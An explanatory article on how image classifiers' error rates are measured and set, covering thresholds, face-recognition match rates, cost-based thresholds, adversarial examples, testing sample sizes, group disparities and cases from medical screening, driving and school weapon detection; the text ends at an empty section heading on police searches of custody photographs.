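# Error Tolerance in Image Classification and When Adversarial Detection Is Required

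## Image classifiers, their mistakes and deliberate attacks

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a label to a picture, such as "dog", "stop sign" or "same person as in the passport photograph". Photo libraries use classifiers to sort holiday pictures, while border agencies, police forces and hospitals use them where mistakes have more serious consequences. Every classifier makes mistakes, most of them because of ordinary problems like blur, poor light or an odd camera angle. An application's error tolerance is the highest rate of each kind of mistake it can accept, given the consequences. Some mistakes happen because a person deliberately alters the picture, or the scene in front of the camera, to get a wrong answer. Defences against such attacks may include an adversarial detector, which looks for signs of manipulation. Whether an application needs one depends partly on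 its error tolerance and partly on whether anyone has a reason to attack it.

### Scores and thresholds

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel at each pixel. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels with three channels, or 150,528 numbers. The classifier, now usually a neural network, computes a score for every possible label using layers of arithmetic whose parameters it has learned from labelled examples. A last step called softmax typically rescales the scores to add up to one, and people then read them as probabilities. The classifier outputs the label with the highest score.

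A classifier needs only one score per image to answer a yes-or-no question. It answers yes if the score is at or above a threshold and no otherwise. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it marks yes, and the false negative rate is the share of actual positives that it marks no. Raising the threshold can only change answers from yes to no. This can remove false alarms but can also miss genuine cases, so the false positive rate falls or stays the same, while the false negative rate rises or stays the same. Lowering the threshold does the reverse. Improving both rates at once requires a better classifier or better images.

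### Labelling, comparing and searching

The usual measure for plain labelling is accuracy, the share of test images that get the right label, or its complement, the error rate. Face recognition needs finer measures because it covers two tasks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs large public tests of face recognition software, sums up the first task as "same person or not?" and the second as "who?"

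One-to-one comparison checks whether two images show the same person, as at a passport gate. The false match rate (FMR) is how often the software wrongly matches images of different people, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is how often it fails to match images of the same person. Testers fix the FMR at a low value and report the resulting FNMR. According to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, an algorithm from the company Iris ID placed 112th in one category of a NIST test with more than 350 entries, and had an FNMR of 0.0108 at an FMR of 0.000001. At that setting, one in a million impostor comparisons succeeds and about 11 in a thousand genuine comparisons fail.

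In one-to-many search, the "Who?" question, the software compares one face with a whole list. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of people not on the list who still produce a match. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people on the list that fail to find them. To measure FNIR, NIST sets a threshold, records a miss unless the right person is returned with a score at or above it, and repeats this for many faces and thresholds. The trade-off is the same as before. NIST notes that a high enough threshold pushes FMR and FPIR towards 0, and FNMR and FNIR towards 1. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) also separates "identification", with a threshold above zero, from "investigation", with the threshold at zero. In an investigation, the software returns its closest candidates however poor the matches are, and a human examiner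 has to review them.

The length of the list matters a great deal. If each comparison has an independent chance FMR of a false match, a search of N people produces at least one with probability

$$\mathrm{FPIR} = 1-(1-\mathrm{FMR})^N \approx N \times \mathrm{FMR},$$

where the approximation holds while FMR is far below 1/N, as NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) sets out. With an FMR of one in a million, a list of 10,000 people gives a false match in about 1% of searches for someone who is not on it. A list of a million gives one in about 63%. Not every algorithm follows the formula (NIST points to one that does and one that does not), but a one-to-one figure that looks superb can still be poor for searching. The face recognition company ROC argued in 2025 that one-to-one tests should move to FMRs of one in ten million or one in a hundred million, while granting that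 the data needed would be a burden.

### Adversarial examples

These rates are all for pictures that nobody has tampered with. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a classifier get it wrong, and the change can be too faint to notice. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the standard example of a network that correctly labels a photograph of a panda but mislabels an altered copy that looks identical to people.

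By 2004, spam senders could beat simple filters by altering their messages, according to NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The history of such attacks on image-reading neural networks begins in 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Biggio, Corona and colleagues independently found much the same method of attack, which they described in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. That paper reached a public archive in 2017.

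The attack uses the same kind of calculation as training. Training computes how the error would change with each of the network's internal settings, then adjusts the settings to reduce the error. An attacker leaves the settings alone and computes how the error would change with each pixel, then adjusts the pixels to increase it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reduced this to a single fast step and attributed the weakness to how nearly linear the networks are. On that account, each of 150,528 tiny changes to the pixel values moves the score in the same direction, and the effects add up.

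The perturbation budget, usually written ε, is the largest change to an image that the defender assumes an attacker will make. The change is commonly measured by either the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the image, or the ℓ2 (Euclidean) norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A budget is hard to interpret without its measure because the two norms can give very different values for the same change. For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 on an image of 150,528 numbers permits a Euclidean change of up to about 39.

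The budget is one part of a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Some attackers will settle for any wrong label, while others need a particular one, such as a match to the holder of a stolen passport. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested both kinds of attack on the same pictures at several resolutions. They found that forcing a particular label was only modestly harder, and that the gap narrowed as the images grew.

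NIST classifies attackers by what they know about the system. White-box attackers know everything, black-box attackers know little or nothing and can at most submit images and read the answers, and grey-box attackers fall in between. White-box access is a strong assumption, useful mainly for worst-case testing. But keeping a model secret gives only limited protection. A black-box attacker can search for the decision boundary with repeated queries, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. The attacker can also build a substitute model, alter an image to fool it, and use that image against the real target. This often works because different models tend to share weaknesses.

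Small pixel budgets are weakest at describing what an attacker can change. Researchers have misled face recognition with printed eyeglass frames and a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers, both of which are visible. Masks and forged video do not fit a pixel budget at all and need their own defences. Real attackers may not use optimisation either. NIST reports that among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had used simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring.

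Defenses against these attacks fall into two broad types. An adversarial detector, or detector for short, runs alongside the classifier and flags or rejects inputs that appear to be manipulated. It can produce both false positives and false negatives. A robust classifier still classifies manipulated inputs correctly when the changes stay within a perturbation budget. Its robust accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly under the strongest attack within that budget.

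### The average and the worst case

An ordinary test draws images from some collection and counts the mistakes. Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to image x, and c(x) for the true label. The test estimates the average error,

$$\Pr\{f(x) \neq c(x)\}.$$

An attacker's prospects depend on something else, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call adversarial risk. In one of its standard versions it is

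$$\Pr\{\text{some } x' \text{ within distance } \varepsilon \text{ of } x \text{ has } f(x') \neq c(x)\}.$$

Average error depends on one point per image, while adversarial risk depends on every point in a ball around that image, where a single misclassified point counts as an error. Testing on more ordinary images makes the estimate of average error more precise but leaves adversarial risk about as uncertain as before. The rarity of misclassified points doesn't protect the classifier, because an attacker doesn't choose points at random.

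In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether an image that keeps its label through thousands of random changes will also keep it through any small change. They split three collections of small images (CIFAR-10, which holds animals and vehicles, Fashion MNIST, which holds clothing, and German traffic signs) into two-class problems and trained a network on each. They also tested two ready-made networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, on 20,480 photographs from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. For each correctly labelled image, they followed the gradient to find the smallest change that flipped the label. Then, on each image where this worked, they tried 2,000 random changes of up to a fixed multiple of that size. They counted an image as vulnerable to noise if even one of the 2,000 flipped its label.

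| Images and network | Numbers per image | Accuracy | Flipped by a chosen change | Of those, flipped by any of 2,000 random changes up to 10 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 784 | 99.4% | 53.0% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 98.5% | 77.0% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 70.8% | 94.2% | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 66.5% | 97.1% | 1.4% |

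The first three rows give medians across two-class problems, on test images. The 40.6% for CIFAR-10 overstates how dangerous noise is, because it counts an image even if only one of 2,000 random changes flipped its label. The label flipped 83 times for one picture of a cat and 4 times for one of an aeroplane. With noise five times the size of the attack, the CIFAR-10 figure drops to 2.6%, and on ImageNet noise of that size flipped almost no labels. An attack that changed each pixel value by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 succeeded on over 93% of the ImageNet pictures.

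The explanation is geometric. Picture an image as a point at distance ε from a flat decision boundary. An attacker walks straight at the boundary. Random noise goes off in some arbitrary direction, and in a space of many dimensions nearly every direction runs almost parallel to the boundary. Sutton and colleagues prove that if one draws a point at random from a ball of radius δ around the image, where δ is at least ε, the chance of landing on the wrong side is at most

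$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2},$$

where n is the number of values in the image. For noise ten times the size of the attack, that works out at about one in ten million for a CIFAR-10 image and less than 10⁻³²⁸ for an ImageNet one. Earlier theory points the same way: *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that, where the boundary curves little, random noise has to be roughly √n times as large as the distance to the boundary. That is 55 times for CIFAR-10 and 388 times for ImageNet.

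Noise caused errors in real networks more often than it would if their boundaries were flat. The cat image failed 83 times in 2,000, compared with a predicted rate of one in ten million. Real boundaries curve, and the attack searched along only one direction per image, so the true distance to the boundary may have been shorter than the one it found. The formula explains why noise misses the weakness better than it predicts how often this happens.

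Sutton and colleagues also show that high accuracy and this hidden weakness can occur together. In their model, the images of each class lie in a ball of radius 1, the two centres are 2ε apart, and a flat boundary runs midway between them. As n grows, it becomes almost certain that the classifier labels a randomly drawn image correctly and that random noise of a fixed size does not change the label. It also becomes almost certain that an attacker can change the label with a chosen change only slightly larger than ε, and the gradient gives exactly the best direction for it.

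These proofs assume that images are not too tightly concentrated inside each ball, which may not hold for real images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured real image classes and found that they occupy regions whose volume shrinks exponentially as resolution rises, which undercuts several well-known proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable. The same finding would weaken the guarantees of the two-ball model, but not the formula for a single image, which does not depend on how images are distributed. Their experiments still found that attacks got easier as images got larger. It is unclear whether the cause is geometry, the data or the design of the networks.

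When Sutton and colleagues removed the gap between the two classes in a variant of their model, so that images could lie right up against the boundary, random noise did expose the weakness, at a rate that did not fade as n grew. Designers want a gap between typical images and the boundary, but that gap also hides the weakness from noise tests. Training the CIFAR-10 networks with even large random noise left them about as easy to attack as before and considerably less accurate on ordinary images.

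## Setting an acceptable error rate

Tests on ordinary images reveal little about attacks, but they do measure everyday mistakes, and a designer can decide in advance how many of those to accept. The designer lists who bears each kind of mistake, puts a price on it, counts the decisions the system will make, estimates the base rate (the share of all images that contain the target), and then chooses the threshold. The arithmetic is short, but setting the prices is hard, and some harms may not have a price.

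False positives and false negatives can affect different people. The owner of a photo library is affected by both the missing pictures and the stray ones. In breast screening, a false positive means worry and further tests for a healthy woman, while a false negative means a later diagnosis for a woman with cancer. When police scan a crowd for wanted people, false alerts affect innocent passers-by and misses affect the public.

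### From prices to a threshold

The basic rule is to give the answer with the lowest expected cost, as Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out. Let p be the probability that an image is a positive, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Answering yes costs C_FP(1 − p) on average, because the answer is wrong with probability 1 − p. Answering no costs C_FN·p. Yes is therefore the cheaper answer when

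$$C_{FP}(1-p) < C_{FN}\,p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

When the two kinds of error have equal costs, the threshold is 0.5. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs, so they don't have to be in money. Elkan notes that a cost can also be wasted time or the severity of an illness, but warns that people often measure different costs from different baselines. A safe way to measure the cost of a mistake is by how much worse the outcome is than if the classifier had labeled the same image correctly.

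Suppose someone searches a library of 10,000 photographs for dogs. A cat in the results takes a second to scroll past, and a missing dog adds perhaps three seconds of searching. The threshold is 1/(1 + 3), so the software should show any picture with more than a one-in-four chance of containing a dog. Even if it got 500 of the 10,000 pictures wrong and every mistake wasted three seconds, the total would be 25 minutes. The owner can tolerate a 5% error rate, and it hardly matters if the threshold is somewhat off.

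The cost of an error can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of credit card fraud, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in customer annoyance and the 2% it would have earned on the sale. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount and the $20 benefit of catching the fraud. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 payment if the probability of fraud is above 23%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 3.8%. Most payments just above these thresholds would be legitimate, but refusing them would still give the bank a better expected return than approving them.

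In medicine, the threshold is often easier to find than how bad each error is, and the formula can be used to work out the ratio between the two errors from the threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The American College of Radiology's reporting system for breast imaging has a much lower threshold. According to *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist’s Approach?*, a finding that has up to a 2% chance of being cancer should be checked again in six months, and anything above that should be biopsied. A 2% threshold implies a ratio of 49 to 1, although a false negative here means a delayed diagnosis, not necessarily a missed one.

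van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, measured the trade-off in the Dutch national programme. During their normal work, 21 radiologists gave each mammogram a suspicion score from −100 to 100. The researchers matched 40,829 of these readings to cancers diagnosed within two years, which let them estimate how many cancers the radiologists would have caught at other thresholds. The radiologists had flagged 2.26% of readings as abnormal. Flagging another half a percentage point, or 5 more per 1,000, would catch about 0.14 more cancers per 1,000. That is roughly 35 extra false alarms for each extra cancer. Flagging half a point fewer would lose about 0.27 cancers per 1,000, and would avoid only about 18 false alarms for each cancer lost.

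The current threshold is therefore better than both alternatives for anyone who thinks a missed cancer is between about 18 and 35 times as bad as a false alarm. A ratio of 50 would justify more recalls, and a ratio of 10 would justify fewer. van der Waal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists' current setting seems to be the best one, mainly because the curve of cancers found against readings flagged bends there. But the best setting also depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm, and they call the choice of a target range "a matter of policy". Two American studies put the best recall rate at 12–14% and 7–9%, and a British one put it at 2.6–4% for women who had attended before. Some of the variation comes from differences in cancer risk and in the time between screenings.

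### Scores that are not probabilities

The formula needs a true probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the images that score 0.8 are positive. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) points out that a fixed cost threshold can miss its intended error rates when a classifier is overconfident. One remedy is to fit a correction that turns scores into calibrated probabilities. Another, described in *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020), is to ignore the formula, try every threshold on a set of labelled images and keep the one with the lowest total cost. Calibration takes more work, but *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that with calibrated scores the user knows how to move the threshold when the costs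 or the mix of images change.

The mix of images often does change, because developers like to train on roughly equal numbers of positives and negatives even when positives are rare in use. Elkan proves a correction for this. If b is the base rate in training and b′ the base rate in use, the corrected probability p′ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}.$$

A cancer classifier trained on equal numbers of each class might give a mammogram a 90% probability of cancer. In the Dutch study, about 7.8 women in 1,000 had cancer. At that base rate, the 90% becomes 6.6%. This still justifies a recall at any of the ratios above 18 to 1, but a doctor who read the 90% as near-certainty would be badly wrong. The correction assumes that only the proportions of the two classes have changed, and that cancers and healthy tissue look the same as they did in training. A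 new type of scanner could break that assumption.

### Letting the classifier decline

A classifier with a reject option can decline to label an image and instead pass it to a person or request a better photograph. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to C. K. Chow in 1957. Suppose every wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a penalty of d. If the most likely label has probability p_max, giving that label carries an average penalty of 1 − p_max. Declining is better when 1 − p_max is greater than d, so Chow's rule is to decline when the top probability is below 1 − d.

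For a yes-or-no question with d = 0.2, the classifier answers yes above 0.8, no below 0.2, and declines in between. If d is 0.5 or more, it never declines, because one of the two answers always has a probability of at least 0.5. The same comparison works when one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose a missed cancer counts as 49, a needless recall as 1 and a second reading as 0.2. The software should then clear a mammogram without a second reading only if the probability of cancer is below 0.2/49, or about 0.4%, recall the woman without one only if the probability is above 80%, and send all other mammograms to the second reader.

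The value of d has to include the reader's mistakes as well as their time. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) reports that how well people catch false matches in face recognition depends on which algorithm produced them and on its security setting. A designer who assumes that human review removes every error will set d too low and send too many images to people who cannot resolve them.

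Chow's rule also deals with only one reason for declining to classify an image. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where an image could plausibly belong to either of two classes, from novelty, where it is unlike anything in the training data. A classifier can be confident about a novel image and wrong, so a low top score doesn't reliably identify novel images.

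Selective classification uses two measures instead of the cost d. Coverage is the share of images that the classifier answers, and selective error is the error rate among those answers. For example, suppose a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 images wrong. If it declines the 200 images with the lowest confidence scores, and these include 35 of the 50 mistakes, coverage falls to 80% and selective error falls from 5% to 1.9% (15 of 800). Plotting selective error against coverage for every confidence cut-off gives a risk-coverage curve.

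*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) compares two ways to choose a point on that curve. A designer can cap the error rate and then classify as many images as possible, or fix the coverage and then make the error rate as low as possible. A hospital that must not exceed a certain error rate would set a cap, provided it has enough staff to read the images the software declines. An office with two reviewers and a fixed daily workload may have to fix the coverage instead. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows how to use a labelled sample to pick a cut-off that keeps the error rate under a chosen cap with a chosen level of confidence. This guarantee holds for images from the same source as the sample, so it does not cover an attacker's images, which come from a different source.

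### Rare targets in large crowds

Even at a low error rate, most alerts can be false if the target is rare, and all of them are false if it is absent. Suppose police cameras compare 100,000 passers-by with a watchlist. Ten of them are on the list and the system finds 90% of those, which gives 9 true alerts. With an FPIR of 0.1%, the other 99,990 people set off about 100 false alerts, so only 9 of the 109 alerts, or 8%, are right. Lowering the FPIR to 0.01% reduces the false alerts to about 10, and 47% of alerts are then right.

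Someone who hears that 99.9% of innocent people pass without an alert may conclude that an alert is 99.9% certain to be right, which is an example of the base rate fallacy. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) argues that European judges and legislators struggle to take base rates into account when they consider the mass screening of travellers. For true alerts to outnumber false ones, the FPIR must be below the base rate multiplied by the share of wanted people found. In this example, that is 0.0001 × 0.9, or 0.009%.

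If officers stopped everyone who set off an alert, they would stop about 11 innocent people for each wanted person at an FPIR of 0.1%. By the cost formula, that would be worthwhile only if missing a wanted person were at least 11 times as bad as stopping an innocent one. At 0.01% the ratio falls to about 1.1. In practice an operator looks at the alert before anyone acts on it, so most false alerts do much less harm than a stop, but one operator can properly check only a limited number of alerts.

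The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), part of the official guidance for British police, suggests an FPIR of 0.1% or less in most situations. It also warns forces that concentrating too much on finding everyone on the list may produce an unmanageable number of false alerts. Raising the threshold would cut the false alerts from 100 to 10, but it might also lose some of the 9 true ones.

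Forces cannot work out the 90% figure from ordinary operation, because nobody knows which wanted people walked past unnoticed. The College's method is to put police officers or staff on a test watchlist, have them walk past the cameras and count the alerts.

### How much testing a claim needs

Rare errors take a lot of testing to rule out. If the true error rate is p, the probability of seeing no errors in N independent trials is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

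$$N \approx \frac{3}{p},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the "rule of three". A tester who wants 95% confidence that a false match rate is below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 independent comparisons without a single error. A claim of one in a million needs about 3 million.

A system whose true error rate is 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of passing such a test, which requires 30,000 comparisons without an error. To have an even chance, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 43,000. Testers who expect some errors can instead use the "rule of 30", which *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) recommends alongside the rule of three. Once a test has produced 30 errors, the tester can be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the observed one. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, reaching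 30 errors takes about 300,000 comparisons.

Most laboratories cannot recruit tens of thousands of people, so they compare each person in a smaller group with every other person in it. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login technology, does this for its stricter levels of certification. According to its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), 245 people give 245 × 244 / 2, or 29,890, different pairs, just about enough to test for an error rate of 1 in 10,000. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of people, so 775 people are enough for 1 in 100,000, and about 2,450 would be enough for 1 in 1,000,000.

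Those pairs are not independent, however, because each person appears in 244 of them, including anyone with an unusually common-looking face. If no person could appear twice, 245 people would supply only 122 comparisons. Mansfield and Wayman call both rules over-optimistic for this reason, and say that the number of people matters more than the number of attempts. They still favour comparing everyone with everyone, because the extra pairs reduce the uncertainty even though they overlap. They add that once a test is large enough, errors from unrepresentative volunteers or an unrepresentative setting outweigh any that more testing could reduce.

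None of the people in these comparisons are trying to fool the system, and the FIDO Alliance requirements state that the resulting rate gives no information about a dedicated attack.

### Averages that hide a group

An overall error rate can be acceptable even when the rate for some of the people it covers is not. In the earlier watchlist example, there were 100 false alerts among 100,000 people. If 90% of the crowd had an FPIR of 0.05% and the other 10% had one of 0.55%, the average would still be 0.1%, within the police guideline. But members of the smaller group would be 11 times as likely to set off a false alert, and they would account for 55 of the 100 alerts.

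The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a company whose staff confronted customers and searched an 11-year-old girl because of false matches. US regulators banned the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years, noting that false positive rates were higher in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities.

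The obvious remedy is to apply the limit to each group separately, but each group then needs its own sample. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of how drug companies look for rare side effects, makes the same point about using the rule of three for patients of a particular age or sex. If a third of FIDO's 245 volunteers belong to one group, those 82 people form 3,321 pairs. Finding no false matches among those pairs would support a false match rate for that group of about 1 in 1,100, not 1 in 10,000. FIDO's optional test for differences between groups covers only false rejections, which are common enough to measure with about 50 people. The false rejection rate must be below 6% in every age, gender and skin tone group, but a product can meet that requirement and still make false matches far more often in one group than in another.

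A mistake can also harm some groups more than others. A traveller wrongly rejected by a passport gate loses a few minutes if a border officer is nearby, but may miss a flight if not. Estimating harm by group means checking whether "passengers" or "passers-by" was too broad an entry in the list of who bears each mistake.

### Prices and fixed limits

Some harms cannot be priced. The Federation of American Scientists also reports that police wrongly jailed a Tennessee grandmother for nearly six months based on a face recognition result. The European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights lists human dignity, private life, freedom of assembly and the right to a fair trial among the interests at stake when police use the technology. The agency's *Facial recognition technology* (2019) adds that people may not know that a camera has captured their face, and so cannot challenge what follows.

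A designer can also fix a maximum false positive rate, preferably for each group, and then reduce misses as far as that limit allows, instead of minimising a weighted total of errors. The College of Policing similarly advises making true alerts as likely as possible while keeping false alerts to a level that the officer in charge accepts. Capping the selective error and then maximising coverage follows the same pattern.

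An economist might object that a limit on the false alert rate implies a judgement about how many false alerts are as bad as one miss. Suppose that loosening the limit from 0.01% to 0.1% would raise the number of wanted people found from 8 to 9 but add 90 false alerts. A police force that refuses has in effect decided that one miss is less bad than 90 false alerts. It might as well state that judgement, which would also make it easier to notice when two parts of an organisation weigh these errors very differently.

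The objection is right about the arithmetic, but a limit on errors holds however large the benefits become. If each error is instead given a weight and traded against benefits, enough small benefits to other people can always outweigh one person's six months in jail, even though that person receives none of them. A limit therefore seems better where a mistake can take away someone's liberty. An explicit weight seems better where the same people bear the harms and enjoy the benefits, as in a photo library or, for the most part, cancer screening.

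Courts have not set a numerical limit on error rates. *Government use of facial recognition technologies under European law* explains that the EU's Court of Justice leaves legislators wide discretion over whether a measure suits its purpose, and that it accepted fingerprints in passports despite a considerable error rate. INCLO, a network of civil liberties organisations, thinks error rates are the wrong focus. Its *Policing FRT* (2026) argues that perfectly accurate face recognition would pose greater risks to rights because it would end anonymity in public. This objection concerns whether to deploy the system at all, so setting an error threshold cannot resolve it.

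A limit on the error rate does not limit the number of people harmed. At an FPIR of 0.1%, scanning 100,000 people produces about 100 false alerts, and scanning 10 million produces about 10,000. A police force that wants to cap the harm also has to restrict how many people it scans or what its officers may do after an alert.

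## Error rates accepted in current uses

Few organisations publish a calculation like the ones above. Many seem to start from the supplier's default threshold, adjust it until the error rate is acceptable, and rely on a later check to catch the remaining errors. That check is the user in a photo library, a second test in medicine, the next frame of video in a car, and an officer in policing. How much error an application can tolerate depends heavily on how reliable the check is.

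### Photo libraries

Nobody sets a formal limit on mistakes in photo search, because users can see them and scroll past. In June 2015, however, Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend as "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the software from using the label.

Rare but serious mistakes barely affect the average error rate. Suppose a system mislabels one picture in 20, and one label in a million is a racist insult. The system would produce a thousand insults in a billion pictures, but eliminating them would lower the error rate only from 5% to 4.9999%. A designer who penalizes every wrong label equally will miss the problem. The penalty has to depend on both the true label and the wrong one, so that it is far larger for calling a person a gorilla than for calling a cat a dog.

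Google in effect decided to accept no false positives for the label "gorilla". WIRED magazine tested the app in 2018 with more than 40,000 animal pictures, and searches for gorillas, chimpanzees and monkeys found nothing. The app still couldn't find a gorilla when The New York Times ran a similar test in 2023. The label's false positive rate was now zero, but only because its false negative rate was 100%. Few users lose much by this, so Google could accept it, but a classifier with these error rates would be useless to a zoologist counting gorillas with camera traps.

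### Medical screening

Medical regulators expect developers to set their targets before a trial begins. The best-known example is IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a complication that can cause blindness. In April 2018 it became the first system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed to give a screening result without a clinician reading the image.

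Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and colleagues tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices. They had set two main targets in advance. Sensitivity, the share of diseased patients that the system flags, had to exceed 85%, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that it clears, had to exceed 82.5%. Sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could have been slightly below the target. The system got usable images from 96% of patients.

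A sensitivity of 87.2% means missing about 13 of every 100 patients who have the disease. The FDA could accept this partly because patients with a negative result come back for another test in 12 months, and retinopathy usually develops slowly. A patient with a false positive sees an eye specialist, a visit that American guidelines recommend regularly for people with diabetes anyway. A comparison with existing care also has to include the many patients who never see a specialist.

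Other bodies have set different limits on the same two errors. The charity now called Diabetes UK long recommended a sensitivity of at least 80% and a specificity of at least 95% for retinopathy screening. IDx-DR's trial results would have met the sensitivity target but not the specificity target. A national programme that sends every patient who tests positive to a hospital clinic has good reason to be strict about false positives.

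The FDA still has no single pass mark. Its rule for this class of software requires developers to report sensitivity, specificity and the share of positive and negative results that are correct, but it doesn't set minimum values, so developers must justify the numbers for each product. Researchers can also define success by comparison with current practice. In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, more than 100,000 women had their mammograms read either by two radiologists without AI or by one or two radiologists with AI support. The researchers decided beforehand that the rate of cancers appearing between screenings could be at most 20% higher with AI. The full results, published in January 2026, put the rate at 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. False positive rates were similar, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without.

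With a relative target like this, researchers don't have to decide how many missed cancers are acceptable. The target carries over the number already accepted in the existing programme, so it works best where people have examined that programme as closely as they have breast screening.

### Driving

A driver-assistance camera may take 30 pictures a second, so missing a pedestrian in one of them need not matter. Software called a tracker links the detections from successive frames, predicts where each object should appear next, and keeps the object in memory for a short time if the detector loses it. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing the same person five times running is

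$$0.1^5 = 0.00001,$$

or one in 100,000. The tracker can also ignore an object until it has appeared in several frames, which filters out brief false alarms. This takes time, though. Five frames last a sixth of a second, in which a car at 100 km/h travels nearly five metres.

The assumption of independence is weak because successive frames show almost the same scene, so whatever hid the pedestrian in one frame will often hide them in the next. If one pedestrian in 1,000 is undetectable throughout the approach, perhaps because of glare or an unusual posture, no number of frames can bring the miss rate below one in 1,000. More frames of the same scene would not have helped in May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry in Florida and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the lorry's white side against a bright sky.

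Combining frames can also fail when detection works. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software then kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier positions. Without that record it couldn't predict that she was crossing the car's path.

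False alarms can persist for the same reasons, causing the car to brake unnecessarily. In 2022 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints of unexpected braking.

Car makers and regulators generally judge a vehicle by its crashes and don't set a limit on errors per frame. In 2017, three researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua) estimated that human driving causes about one death per million hours, and argued that society would want automated cars to cause no more than one per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this through test driving alone would take about 3 billion hours without a death. Until a car can meet such a standard, a human driver usually has to catch its errors, and drivers' attention tends to wander when the software is good.

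### Weapon detection in schools

Some schools use software to detect guns in security camera footage. A missed gun could lead to deaths, which is a reason to set a low threshold for alerts, and the schools rely on people to dismiss the resulting false alarms.

On 20 October 2025 this arrangement failed at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. A system from Omnilert flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who had been holding a crisp packet outside the school. The school district's security staff reviewed and cancelled the alert. The principal didn't realise this and contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed Allen, searched him and found no weapon. Omnilert said it regretted the incident but that the system had worked as intended, because its purpose is to get a person to check an image quickly.

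Omnilert has a point about the software, since a person did check the image and reached the right answer. But the alarm reached people before the correction did. A school that relies on reviewers to catch false alarms needs to ensure either that nobody can call the police until the review is over or that a cancellation reaches everyone who received the alert, though both measures carry risks if the gun is real.

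Even with the low threshold, the system can miss a real gun. In January 2025 a student shot and killed another student at Antioch High School in Nashville, which also used Omnilert. The school district said the system had raised no alarm because the gunman was too far from the camera. The system later raised an alarm for the weapons of responding police officers.

### Police searches of custody photographs

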